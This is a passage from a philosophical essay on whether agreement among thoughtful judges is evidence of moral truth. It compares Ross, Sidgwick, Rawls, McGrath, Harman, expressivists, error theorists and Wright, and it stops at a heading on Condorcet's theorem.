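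Agreement can still help in two ways. If many careful people say they see that a principle is true, someone who does not yet see it has a reason to think again. Agreement can also help check whether a principle is self-evident, since false principles can feel obvious too. If mature people can all see the truth of a self-evident principle, we should expect wide agreement among them, and wide disagreement would be a reason to doubt that the principle is self-evident.

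Agreement on a moral principle is stronger evidence when more people have seen the truth of the principle for themselves. Ross thought that many people probably accept most of their moral principles on authority all their lives. But he argued that not everyone can have accepted a principle this way. A may believe it because B asserted it, and B because C did, but somebody must have believed it without being told. That person could still have been wrong. If 1,000 people agree, but 950 of them simply accepted what the other 50 told them, we have at most 50 separate judgements.

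Ross's certainty about his list is also open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points out that he first lists justice as a *prima facie* duty, a few pages later treats it as a good we have a duty to promote, and later still seems to call it a duty again. If he could waver about one item, we may wonder how he could be certain of the others. But his wavering is a better reason to doubt that justice belongs on the list than to doubt that injuring people counts against an act, since he never wavered about that.

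### Why verdicts on particular acts are only probable

Ross thought that a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows logically from self-evident premises, and that a moral judgement about a particular act meets neither condition. It is not self-evident, because an act has many morally relevant features and will probably affect many people in ways that nobody can foresee. It does not follow from the principles of duty, because no further principle fixes how much each duty weighs against the others. Judging an act is in this respect like judging the overall beauty of a poem, which nobody calculates from the ways in which the poem is beautiful and the ways in which it is not.

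In the promise case, Ross claims to know that the promise counts in favour of meeting the friend and that the accident counts in favour of stopping to help. He claims only that stopping is probably the right act.

An example in the Gifford Lectures helps to explain why some verdicts are much more probable than others. Suppose we can say only that one good thing is worth between two and three units and another between three and four. Together they are worth between five and seven. If a third is also worth between five and seven, we can't tell whether it is worth more than the other two combined, but if it is worth at least eight, we can be sure that it is.

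Ross believed that we compare duties in much the same way, so the example extends to them. Suppose a trivial promise weighs between one and two, and the duty to help the victims of a serious accident weighs between eight and twelve. Anyone whose weights fall within these ranges will agree that one should help. Now suppose the promise to attend the wedding weighs between four and seven, and the duty to help with a sprained ankle weighs between three and five. Someone who puts them at six and three will go to the wedding, while someone who puts them at four and five will stay with the stranger. We should therefore expect people who share Ross's principles to agree about the accident and disagree about the ankle. These numbers are invented, and Ross thought nobody could weigh duties so exactly.

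In the same lecture, Ross says that when one obligation is much more stringent than another, we seem able to grasp this with certainty. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that verdicts are never certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a lecturer who can save a drowning child only by missing an appointment with a student. Many people would be as certain that the lecturer should save the child as they are of any *prima facie* duty. The two claims are compatible if Ross was certain only about which duty weighs more. The verdict also depends on what will happen, and he observed that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. A forecast with two independent steps, each with an even chance of being right, has only a one in four chance of being right overall.

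Ross uses agreement as evidence for verdicts on particular acts. When the people whose moral judgement we most respect pronounce the same judgement on an act, he says, this is "some guarantee that objectivity has been attained". Anyone may weigh two duties badly, through haste or a personal quirk, but several careful people are less likely to all err in the same direction. Their agreement is no evidence, however, about consequences that none of them foresaw. Suppose they all advised breaking a promise to meet a friend in order to help accident victims. If the friend needed the meeting desperately and the victims would have been fine without help, then on Ross's view the advice was mistaken, though nobody was to blame.

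Disagreement about a verdict also need not cast doubt on the principles behind it. Ross expected equally good people to differ in many hard cases. He said that they could not all be right, but that it was often impossible to tell who was. A dispute about the wedding should make both sides less confident of their verdicts, but it is no reason to doubt that promises and injuries both matter, since both sides assume this. If thoughtful people denied that the promise counted at all, there would be reason to doubt the principle that promises matter.

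Ross gives the infliction of pain for no reason as an example of an act that we see directly to be wrong. Agreement that cruelty for fun is wrong therefore comes close to agreement on the principle that we should not injure others. In the promise case, people must also agree, at least roughly, on how much two reasons weigh.

Ross placed what he called *media axiomata*, or middle principles, between principles and verdicts. One example is that indiscriminate charity is wrong. These rules depend on what acts of a certain kind usually lead to, and the Gifford Lectures give common opinion more authority on them than on anything else. A person who lightly breaks such a rule is like a child who trusts their own very short experience over that of older people. Agreement on the rules is evidence because many generations have seen the results, as it would be in farming or medicine. Ross nevertheless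 kept an open mind about these rules, because changed circumstances can make an old one obsolete.

### Sidgwick's requirement that experts agree

A generation before Ross, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick set a higher standard for self-evidence. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he gave four conditions that a seemingly self-evident principle must meet to have the highest attainable certainty. Its terms must be clear and precise, careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident, it must be consistent with other such principles, and people who are equally able to judge must not disagree about it.

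Sidgwick included the condition about agreement because he held that truth is the same for all minds. If two people contradict each other, one of them is wrong, and if I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, I can't stay confident. He called the absence of disagreement a "negative condition" of certainty. Someone who accepts a principle only because others do has neither seen that it is true nor proved it, though Sidgwick thought most people have practically no other basis for their most important beliefs.

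Likelihood ratios can represent this difference between the effects of agreement and disagreement. Suppose experts agree on 95% of true principles and, because they share an education, on 70% of false ones. Agreement is then about 1.4 times as likely if a principle is true as if it is false (0.95 / 0.70), which raises an even chance that it is true to only 58%. A lack of agreement is one sixth as likely if the principle is true as if it is false (0.05 / 0.30), which lowers an even chance to 14%. On these invented figures, a lack of expert agreement is much stronger evidence against a principle than agreement is for it.

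Sidgwick concluded that the rules of common-sense morality mostly fail his tests. Nearly everyone accepts them while they are vague, but people disagree about the precise versions. "Keep your promises" sounds obvious until we ask whether it covers a promise obtained by fraud, or one made before circumstances changed. In *Sidgwick's Philosophical Intuitions*, Anthony Skelton explains that Sidgwick found the rules either unclear or, when clear, disputed or in conflict with each other.

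The idea of a *prima facie* duty gives Ross a partial answer. A rule that we must always keep promises needs exceptions, and people disagree about what they are. The claim that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it needs far fewer, and it does not contradict the claim that distress always counts in favour of helping. But Ross gets wider agreement partly by claiming less. Much of the dispute about exceptions becomes a dispute about how much weight each duty has, and Sidgwick could still ask whether a promise obtained by fraud counts for anything.

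Ross has more trouble with the requirement that experts agree. Moore and the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall were as able as he was, and both held that our only basic duty is to produce good. By Sidgwick's rule, Ross should have become neutral about whether a promise creates a duty of its own. He could reply that he had reason to suspect their judgement, since he thought their theory led them to exaggerate how much one broken promise harms general confidence. They could answer that his upbringing had led him to exaggerate the importance of promises. All three still agreed that we should normally keep promises. Their agreement supports that weaker claim, but not Ross's further claim that the duty is basic.

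Expert agreement can also be temporary. Ross declined to discuss egoism and the theory that right acts are those that produce the most pleasure, partly because so many moral philosophers agreed that neither was satisfactory. A few years later he wrote that to attack hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, was to flog "a dead or dying horse". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a recent resurgence of hedonism. Ross also gave arguments against hedonism, and these may be sound even though the agreement has weakened.

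### Rawls's competent judges

The American philosopher John Rawls used the agreement of good judges without claiming that anything was self-evident. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for a reasonable way to settle conflicts between people's interests. He began by describing competent judges, who have normal intelligence, know the ordinary facts of life and the usual consequences of common acts, reason well, keep an open mind, try to allow for their own prejudices, and can imagine other people's interests with sympathy.

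Rawls then selected the judgements that such people make in favourable circumstances, which he called considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and given each side a fair hearing, and must feel sure of the answer. The judgement must be stable, meaning that other competent judges reach it in similar cases at other times. It also must not come from deliberately applying a moral principle, since Rawls wanted to use the judgements to test principles.

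The next step is to find principles that would lead anyone who applied them intelligently to the same verdicts. Principles could fit the judgements without being reasonable to follow, so Rawls set further tests. Competent judges should come to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should help settle cases that had seemed hard. If a principle conflicts with one of their considered judgements, the judges should sometimes prefer to give up the judgement.

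Rawls's procedure reverses Ross's order of confidence in the promise case. Ross is certain that promises and distress both matter, but regards the verdict that one should stop and help as probable opinion. Rawls would start from that verdict, provided that competent judges are sure of it and generally share it, and would treat any principle about promises as a hypothesis to test against many such verdicts. Judges can feel sure of a verdict without knowing that it is true.

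Rawls counts a judgement as considered only if it is stable across competent judges, so their agreement on considered judgements is partly a result of this requirement. It would be a mistake to cite that agreement as a discovery. It would be more informative to learn how many judgements pass the test and whether a few principles fit them all. The procedure would have failed if hardly any judgements passed, or if every case needed its own principle.

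Rawls later developed the procedure into reflective equilibrium, the method that disappointed Smith, and thought he had found it in Sidgwick. Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, reports that Rawls read Sidgwick as defending utilitarianism because it fits common-sense morality better than its competitors do. The philosopher Peter Singer read him as relying on self-evident principles instead. Agreement in ordinary moral judgements is central to Sidgwick's case for utilitarianism on Rawls's reading, but on Singer's the case could survive a good deal of conflict with common opinion.

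Rawls did not claim self-evidence, so he did not have to explain how anyone sees a moral truth. But he also claimed less for his results. In 1951 he held that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules, not on whether special moral entities exist. A moral realist needs another argument to get from "these principles fit what competent judges think" to "these principles are true."

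### Audi's more modest version of self-evidence

Intuitionism is the view that we can know basic moral truths without inferring them from anything else. It fell into disrepute in the 1940s and began to recover towards the end of the century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014). Stratton-Lake says in *Intuition, Self-evidence, and understanding* that Robert Audi has done more than anyone to defend the claim that basic moral principles are self-evident.

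For Audi, a truth is self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and enough for knowledge if one believes it on that basis. Understanding may take time. For example, it is self-evident by this definition that nobody can have great-grandchildren unless there have been at least four generations of people, but many readers will need a moment to see this. A person can understand a self-evident truth and still not believe it, perhaps because of a mistaken theory. Audi can therefore explain how Moore could understand what a promise is and yet deny that it creates a duty of its own.

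Audi does not require certainty, and he allows other evidence for a self-evident principle, including an argument from a more general one. Agreement can therefore matter more on Audi's view than on Ross's. Someone who finds a principle fairly credible from understanding it can become more confident on learning that others who understand it also accept it, and less confident on learning that they do not.

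Stratton-Lake doubts that understanding a claim can by itself justify believing it. He thinks the justification comes from intuition, a state in which the claim seems true to someone. In *Rossian Intuitionism without Self-Evidence?* (2022), Kaspar asks whether Ross's theory could do without self-evidence altogether. If a moral belief is justified because it seems true, then people who agree on it are like witnesses who report the same thing. To weigh their agreement as evidence, we would need to know how often their impressions are right and whether they formed them independently.

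### Whether the convictions are inherited prejudice

The moral convictions Ross treated as data may be only what his society taught him. Sidgwick had warned that people mistake an opinion for a self-evident truth when they have heard it often enough. He gave the example that people often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as what is right, although the only authority on politeness is the custom of polite society. He noticed that other people's moral codes usually contain something that looks merely conventional to us, and concluded that ours probably does too. Ross conceded that some of our strongest moral repulsions might have their historical origins in forgotten "totems and fetishes".

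The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought concessions like this did not go far enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he charged in a 1971 work that Ross's position is parochial. He later objected to reflective equilibrium on similar grounds, arguing that the convictions people bring into balance may all come from prejudice, and that more reflection will not make them a sound basis for morality. Singer has argued that many of our intuitions are left over from our evolutionary past or from religions and customs we no longer accept, so we should not reject a moral theory merely for conflicting with them.

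Past agreement about slavery illustrates the objection. Aristotle was thoughtful and well educated, and Ross, who translated some of his works, admired his method of starting from the opinions of the many and the wise. Yet Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. If a philosopher in ancient Athens had collected the convictions of people like Aristotle, the data would have included a defence of slavery.

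Ross could answer that he trusted other kinds of conviction more than this kind. He separates the essential convictions, which he regards as knowledge, from fallible opinions based on an imperfect study of how "certain institutions or types of action" work. Slavery is an institution, so opinions about it are among the fallible ones. In the Gifford Lectures he also praises William Wilberforce, the British politician who campaigned against the slave trade and slavery, for becoming convinced of a duty that people around him did not recognise. On Ross's account, the defenders of slavery could have condemned it by applying a principle they already accepted, that we should not injure others.

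But they disagreed with Wilberforce about who the "others" were, or at least about how much injuries to enslaved people counted. Part of this disagreement came from false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and part was plainly moral. Agreement on the wording of a general principle can therefore hide disagreement about whom it protects, which weakens Ross's claim that thoughtful people have long known the same basic principles.

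The reply also creates a difficulty for his case against Moore. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if Ross allows people to revise most of common morality, he can't so easily fault other theories for conflicting with it, while if he defends common morality more fully, he can be accused of parochialism. He could take a position between these, because his argument about the dying men needs only the conviction that a promise counts in itself, and he could keep that while giving up much else. He would still have to show that this conviction was not a product of training. Promises are useful, so parents and teachers have a reason to teach children to respect them, and those children might grow up feeling that a promise binds in itself whether or not it does.

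Defenders of Ross can point out that his critics need moral premises too. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have defended Sidgwick's principle, which they regard as self-evident, that one person's good matters no more from an impartial point of view than anyone else's. If having a history discredits a conviction, it discredits this one as well. If careful reflection can clear the principle of suspicion, the critics need to explain why it can't also clear the principle that we should not injure others. They may be able to, but only by comparing the histories of particular convictions, not by giving a general warning about prejudice.

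Ross was confident that people make fairly steady progress towards moral truth, as they do towards scientific truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we can check progress in science independently, but apparently not in ethics. Huemer's historical argument about slavery is one attempt to supply such a check. Psychologists have also tested whether people's moral intuitions change with the order or wording of the cases, which bears on how far we can trust the convictions Ross started from.

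### Who counts as thoughtful

Ross's choice of judges may also be circular. He appeals at different times to the plain man, to thoughtful and well-educated people, to "the best people", and to those whose judgement we have learned most to respect. These groups may disagree. Plain people are numerous and have no theory to defend, but they may never have examined their opinions. The best people have presumably examined theirs, but we may have picked them because they share our opinions. Convergentists face the same difficulty in describing ideal judges.

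Rawls saw this danger in 1951 and said that we must not define competent judges by their verdicts or principles. If we did, we could not cite their use of a principle as a reason to accept it. His own criteria are not entirely neutral, since they include sympathy, and slave owners might have thought sympathy for enslaved people misplaced. But the criteria do not mention slavery or promises, so a panel of judges who met them could reach a verdict we did not expect or want. If we would dismiss any panel that did so, we are using the panel only to confirm what we already think.

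For the basic principles, Ross can also avoid the circle without a panel, by asking readers to reflect for themselves. "Thoughtful" then describes what they have to do. Sidgwick similarly asked readers to consult their own moral consciousness and the people whose judgement they were prepared to rely on. But this approach works only by making agreement less important. It also leaves Ross with little to say to a reader who reflects carefully and still does not see what he sees.

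Ross could say that such a reader lacks the necessary maturity. But if the only sign of maturity is accepting the principle, all mature people will accept it whether it is true or false, and the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1. We need some other sign, such as being able to state the objections to one's own view fairly, or having changed one's mind in response to an argument. Moore and Sidgwick were mature by any such standard, and neither accepted that promises create a basic duty. It would be much harder to find people like them who see nothing wrong with cruelty for fun.

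## Views on which agreement shows less, or something else

Convergentists and Rossians rely on different judges, but both expect good judges to agree on at least some moral truths. Other philosophers do not expect this, or think moral agreement is a sign of something other than truth as realists understand it. They can all accept a survey's finding that nearly everyone condemns cruelty for fun, but they disagree about what it is evidence of.

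### Realism that does not expect agreement

Many realists think that rational and well-informed people would agree about the moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Wiggins's version, that a truth "will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Realism without Convergence* that we have no reason to think realism implies this, and that it commits realists only to trivial claims about convergence. One such claim would be that people who knew every moral truth would agree about morality. If she is right, a moral claim could be true even if rational people who knew all the nonmoral facts would never agree on it.

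Many people find it odd to suppose that true moral principles could be hidden from them. Anti-realists can explain this easily, because on most of their views moral truth is never far from human thought, but realists need another explanation. The continuum hypothesis, a mathematical claim about the sizes of infinite sets, might be beyond human understanding, and there is nothing paradoxical about that. *Ethics: How Hard Can It Be?* (2025) asks why our access to moral facts should be any more secure if they are as independent of us as mathematical facts.

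Most realists hold that people can discover some moral facts in good conditions, so they can treat agreement as evidence where people's beliefs track the facts. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, regards the correlation between our normative beliefs and independent normative truths as the hardest thing for a realist to explain. Without that correlation, agreement would not be evidence of moral truth.

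McGrath is fairly optimistic that moral beliefs can track the truth. In a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, McGrath (2023) proposes that people can gain moral knowledge in all the ways they gain ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same things can go wrong. On her view, someone can acquire moral knowledge just by picking up a belief from the people around them, even if they can't say why it is true. It can also be reasonable to adopt a moral view because another person holds it, even if that person has no extra nonmoral information.

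On her account, people's conduct can be evidence too. Phillips (2020) describes such a case in *Moral Knowledge*, a review of the book. You believe that a practice is seriously wrong, and that your neighbour would never regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you find out that she regularly engages in the practice. You might reasonably become less sure that it is wrong. Suppose you were 80% sure, and thought there was a 10% chance that she would do it if it were wrong and a 50% chance if it were not. Your odds that it is wrong fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of about 44%. Phillips finds the argument persuasive, but points out that the discovery bears on the practice only because you believe your neighbour is a good person.

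Agreement in moral judgements can be misleading evidence. McGrath observes that otherwise upright people may do something seriously wrong when their society does not recognise it as wrong, and that this makes reform harder. In a slave society, a kind neighbour who owns slaves is evidence that owning slaves is acceptable, and a street of kind slave owners is more evidence. Looking for better judges does not help much, because we tend to credit people with good moral sense when their verdicts match ours. McGrath still thinks that comparing opinions can provide evidence and help people improve their own judgement.

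In a 2008 paper, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGrath argued that you do not know a moral claim is true if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Her rule resembles Sidgwick's requirement that experts agree, and she applied it to contested topics such as capital punishment and eating meat. King (2011) replies in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that her key premise lacks adequate support and that there is good reason to think it false. The rule does not threaten beliefs that nearly everyone shares, because McGrath treats being an outlier as a reason not to regard someone as an equal, whatever their other credentials. Discounting dissenters in this way seems sensible when they defend cruelty for fun, but it would also have meant discounting the first people to condemn slavery.

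McGrath uses slavery to show that a moral claim can seem obvious at one time and not at another. According to Phillips, she writes that the claim that slavery is unjust would have seemed obviously false to countless people who thoroughly understood it, whereas hardly anyone who understood "1 + 1 = 2" can ever have thought it false. Phillips answers that Ross's principles are better examples of self-evident moral claims. It would be much harder to show that countless people rejected the claim that an act's causing pain is a reason not to do it. If so, a realist has some reason to give more weight to agreement about what counts as a reason for or against an act than to agreement about institutions such as slavery.

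Realists who give up convergence also have to explain how people who would never agree can be talking about the same thing, a problem that *Normative realism* examines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons about a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its inhabitants use the word "right" to guide their conduct, as we do, but they apply it in response to whether acts satisfy certain duties. Horgan and Timmons suppose that we apply it in response to whether acts maximise happiness. On Richard Boyd's realist theory, roughly, a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use, so "right" would refer to different properties on the two planets. If both populations said it was right to help the accident victim, neither statement would support the other, just as when people in two different towns both say that the station is on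 the left.

None of this makes agreement an argument for realism. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch concludes that moral disagreement has almost no weight of its own against realism. If disagreement had none, agreement could have none in realism's favour either.

### Truth relative to a group

Relativists treat agreement as evidence of something more local than a universal moral truth. Harman accepted a form of each of the three claims he separates in *What Is Moral Relativism?*: that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, that moral judgements refer implicitly to a person, a group or a set of standards, and that conflicting judgements about the same case can both be right.

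Harman says in the PhilPapers abstract of "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975) that morality arises when a group of people come to a tacit understanding about their relations with one another. On this view, that understanding is a kind of agreement that creates the group's morality, and agreement on a particular verdict is evidence of what the understanding requires. Members can be wrong about what it requires, perhaps because they have a fact wrong or have not noticed that a rule they accept covers a new case. Similarly, native speakers make grammatical mistakes, and what most of them accept is very good evidence of what is grammatical, but only in their own language.

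Suppose pollsters find that 95% of people in each of ten societies condemn cruelty for fun. For a realist, all ten results bear on the same claim, but on Harman's view each result bears mainly on what is true relative to that society's understanding, so the results from the other nine societies add little evidence about it.

According to the encyclopedia article *Harman, Gilbert (1938–)*, Harman held that a moral demand applies to someone only if they accept it, or reject it out of ignorance. On this view, a slave owner who knew all the relevant facts and still rejected the demand to free his slaves would not be subject to it, however many outsiders thought he should be. Harman limited the thesis to judgements that a person ought to have done something, or was right or wrong to do it, which seems to leave room for condemning slavery as an institution. It is also unclear whose understanding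 counts. Enslaved people were hardly willing parties to an arrangement that gave them so little, so a survey of their owners would not reveal the morality of the whole society.

*What Is Harman Style Relativism* objects that Harman never explains well enough how to determine what would make each moral judgement true. Without this explanation, we can't assess his view or tell which survey answers refer to the same standards, and so which ones we may count together.

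David Wong gives agreement between groups a larger role. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities*, he denies that there is a single true morality, but thinks that human nature and the functions of morality limit which moralities can be true. He calls this view pluralistic relativism. According to another review, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, these limits make different moralities likely to share many features, but still allow more than one true morality.

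If nearly every society condemns cruelty for fun, Wong can take this as a sign that no adequate morality permits it. The judgement would then be true relative to all adequate moralities, which is close to what a realist wants. He would expect less agreement about the wedding and the sprained ankle, because he thinks people often share basic values but rank them differently. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong also discusses moralities centred on relationships and moralities centred on autonomy. One might guess that those centred on relationships would give more weight to a friend's wedding.

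Slavery is a problem for any such inference. So many societies practised it that someone counting societies a few centuries ago might have concluded that an adequate morality could permit it. Wong could reply that slavery defeats the purposes for which people need morality, but that argument doesn't depend on how many societies accepted slavery.

### Agreement as shared attitude

For an expressivist, a thousand people who call cruelty wrong share an attitude towards it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expressivists and other non-cognitivists deny that moral convictions are beliefs and see moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes. If the attitudes are desires, for example, people disagree when their desires cannot all be satisfied together. On Ayer's blunt version, there is no moral truth for agreement to support, and survey answers are evidence only about the people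 who gave them.

Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard try to preserve more of ordinary moral talk. In his quasi-realism, Blackburn starts from attitudes and tries to explain how people can still properly speak of moral truth, knowledge and mistakes. On his view, someone who says it is true that cruelty is wrong is just condemning cruelty again. Saying "I may be mistaken about eating meat" roughly means allowing that I might change my attitude if I became better informed or more sympathetic. Gibbard held that judging an act wrong means accepting norms that call for guilt in the person who did it and anger in others.

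For a quasi-realist, the claim that agreement is evidence of wrongness is also a moral stance. Anyone who accepts it is prepared to let certain people's attitudes influence their own, and has to defend this by saying what is good about how those people formed their attitudes. Perhaps they listened to the victims and had nothing to gain. A quasi-realist can likewise dismiss the old agreement about slavery by condemning attitudes that grew out of greed and contempt. A realist may complain that this lets people choose which agreement to count. But if McGrath is right that we generally identify good moral judges by our own moral standards, realists do much the same.

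Expressivists can hold that people should give some weight to each other's judgements. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard argued that a person who trusts their own judgement cannot consistently deny all authority to other people, because other people helped to shape that judgement.

A harder problem is that reasoning from agreement puts moral claims inside longer sentences, such as "If everyone condemns cruelty, it is probably wrong." Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, gives an example: stealing is wrong; if stealing is wrong, conniving at stealing is wrong; so conniving at stealing is wrong. Anyone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion is irrational. Blackburn once proposed that the second premise expresses approval of also disapproving of conniving if one disapproves of stealing. On this account, someone who has the attitudes in both premises but does not mind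 conniving merely fails to live up to their own values. Wright thinks this is much too mild a fault to match the irrationality, though he acknowledges that expressivists have made other proposals.

His objection also applies to evidence. Suppose someone accepts that agreement is a sign of wrongness, learns that everyone condemns a practice, and remains as indifferent to it as before. We would normally say this person has ignored evidence. On Blackburn's early proposal, they have only failed to adopt an attitude they would approve of having.

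Likelihood ratios cause a related difficulty because they change how confident a person is, for example from 50% to 67%, and confidence is different from the strength of an attitude. A person can be certain that a small lie is slightly wrong but unsure whether eating meat is very wrong or perfectly acceptable. An expressivist therefore has to find one feature of the attitude that corresponds to confidence and another that corresponds to how wrong the act seems.

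Expressivism has an advantage over realism when it comes to action. If agreement persuades a realist that an act has a certain property, the realist can still ask whether to do it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that the only people who avoid this problem are non-cognitivists who treat what one ought to do and what to do as the same question. On their view, someone who has let other people's agreement settle the moral question has already formed an intention.

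### If no moral judgement is true

As Wright explains, J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, argued in *Ethics* (1977) that moral judgements could be true only if there were properties that are reason-giving by their very nature, and that science gives us no grounds to believe in such properties. On this view, positive moral judgements, which claim that something is right, wrong, good or bad, are never true. Agreement can't be evidence that any of them is, because multiplying odds of zero by any finite likelihood ratio gives zero.

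Few people are that sure of the error theory, but even a moderate suspicion that it is correct limits how much agreement can raise confidence in a moral judgement. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and would be 90% sure that eating meat is wrong if the theory were false. They should be 45% sure overall. If wide agreement raised the 90% to 99%, the overall figure would rise only to 49.5%. It could rise above 50% only if agreement also made the error theory less probable.

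Mackie's argument from relativity gives a reason to doubt that agreement in moral judgements is evidence of moral truth. He thought that different ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than the idea that people perceive objective values, mostly very badly. On his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of this kind might also explain agreement. Almost any way of life needs some restraint on violence, so nearly every society would condemn cruelty whether or not there were moral facts. Agreement would then be evidence of shared needs and habits. But people could have formed their convictions this way even if there were moral facts, so the explanation removes a reason for believing in moral facts without showing that there are none.

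Philosophers who accept that pain is bad, and who are no less competent than error theorists, also greatly outnumber them. Someone who defers to the majority of equally able judges would therefore reject the error theory. An error theorist can reply that the majority have all made the same mistake about what exists, and that an atheist likewise need not abandon atheism merely because most people believe in God.

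Wright also objects that if we have learned from philosophy that moral opinions are no better than superstition, we should apparently stop making moral claims and letting them restrict what we do. Error theorists usually answer that a false claim can still serve a purpose. Hartry Field defended mathematics in this way, as a set of falsehoods that help people draw safe conclusions about the physical world. Morality's purpose might be to help people cooperate. Agreement would then matter again, because a rule works better when everyone accepts it. But if people already have a standard for which moral claims are acceptable, Wright asks why we should not simply call the claims that meet it true.

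### Wright's test for a stronger notion of truth

Wright proposes that moral claims can be true in a modest sense. People assert, deny and reason with them, and judge them by recognised standards, and he thinks this is enough to make them capable of truth. But what truth consists in may vary with the subject, and he compares this to identity. Being the same physical object over time arguably consists in following a continuous path through space, whereas two collections have the same number of members if the members pair off one to one.

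Wright suggests that truth in ethics might consist in superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if some body of information justifies it and no addition or improvement to that information would undo the justification. Unlike the convergentist's ideal, this does not require a final stage at which people know everything relevant. Agreement is evidence of superassertibility if it has survived new facts and criticism, as agreement about cruelty has and agreement about slavery did not. Wright leaves open whether moral standards would gradually lead different cultures to agree. If those standards are irreducibly local, agreement within one culture shows only what its own standards durably support.

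Realists want more than this. They think that a true moral belief represents a fact that is independent of moral thinking, somewhat as a photograph represents a scene. If two photographs of one scene are incompatible, something must be wrong with a camera or with how someone used it. Wright argues that anyone who thinks moral beliefs represent facts in this way must also accept that whenever two people disagree about morality, at least one of them has a cognitive shortcoming, such as ignorance, bad reasoning or prejudice. He called this condition cognitive command in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He makes an exception for disagreements that arise only because a question is vague.

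A subject has cognitive command if any disagreement about it must involve a cognitive fault. Counting has it, because if one person counts 199 steps in a tower and another counts 201, at least one of them has made a mistake. Comedy apparently lacks it, since two people can disagree about a joke without either having missed anything. Wright doubts that ethics has it. He accepts that confusion, ignorance and prejudice often cause moral disagreements, but a realist has to show that some such fault *must* be present in every case. That will seem unlikely to anyone who thinks that people can disagree about mercy killing or the moral status of animals without a cognitive fault.

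Wright adds a test of whether a fact explains anything besides people's beliefs about it and the effects of those beliefs. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips on it and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. A moral fact, such as someone's obligation, may help to explain why people believe in the obligation, but Wright finds it hard to think of anything else it explains unless somebody first recognises it.

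A realist could try to pass the test of cognitive command by saying that one side in every moral dispute lacks moral insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that William Tolhurst considered answering a related sceptical argument by appealing to a special ability to detect moral truth, but thought that anyone who relied on this ability would take on "a significant theoretical debt". If the only sign that people lack the ability is that they reach the wrong verdict, anyone could claim cognitive command for comedy too.

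McGrath could instead reject the test, because her realism does not require faultless people to agree. Wright exempts realists who think the truth may be entirely beyond our knowledge. But such a realist can no longer rely on the comparison with cameras, which made it easy to see why agreement would be a sign of truth.

If ethics has cognitive command, judges without cognitive faults can disagree only on vague questions. We should then expect careful people to agree if they are all getting things right, though people who share the same fault could also agree. If ethics lacks cognitive command, careful people may agree only because they have similar sensibilities, as friends may laugh at the same jokes. Bernard Williams, whom Hassan quotes, thought that human beings might well come to agree in ethics, but that it would be wrong to say that how things are had guided them to agreement. Hassan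 complains that Williams doesn't argue for this, and Wright's tests partly supply an argument.

Wright does not think it would matter much if ethics failed them. People could still call a moral opinion mistaken and criticise those who hold it, but sometimes only a person with moral commitments could recognise the fault. Davis counts him as an earlier defender of divergentism, since he accepted both moral truth and the possibility of deep disagreement.

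### The six positions compared

| Position | Does agreement bear on truth? | Whose agreement? | On what kind of judgement? | Under what further condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergentist | Yes, as a sign of what ideal judges would accept | Informed people who can criticise freely, including those whom the practice affects | Judgements that have survived criticism | Actual agreement predicts ideal convergence |
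| Rossian | Yes, but reflection on the principles themselves matters more | Thoughtful people who have considered the matter for themselves | Mainly *prima facie* duties; verdicts are only probable | The convictions are more than inherited prejudice |
| Realism without convergence | Sometimes | People whose moral beliefs track the facts | Any judgement on which they are reliable | They are talking about the same property |
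| Relativism | Yes, but only on truth relative to a group's norms | Members of the group; on the pluralistic version, also people in many different groups | What the group's norms require; on the pluralistic version, also what every adequate morality requires | The members understand their norms and know the relevant facts |
| Expressivism and quasi-realism | On the blunt version, no; for quasi-realists, saying that it does is itself a moral stance | People whose way of forming attitudes one approves of | Any moral judgement | One can defend relying on these people on moral grounds |
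| Error theory | No, since no positive moral judgement is true | Nobody's | None | No condition would be enough |

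## Whether the judges are reliable and independent

Convergentists, Rossians and relativists disagree about what moral judges have to get right, but anyone who treats the judges' agreement as evidence assumes that they tend to get it right. The agreement of a thousand people is much better evidence than one person's opinion only if the thousand are not all right, or all wrong, for the same reason. A theorem about voting shows how much depends on these two assumptions.

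### Condorcet's theorem

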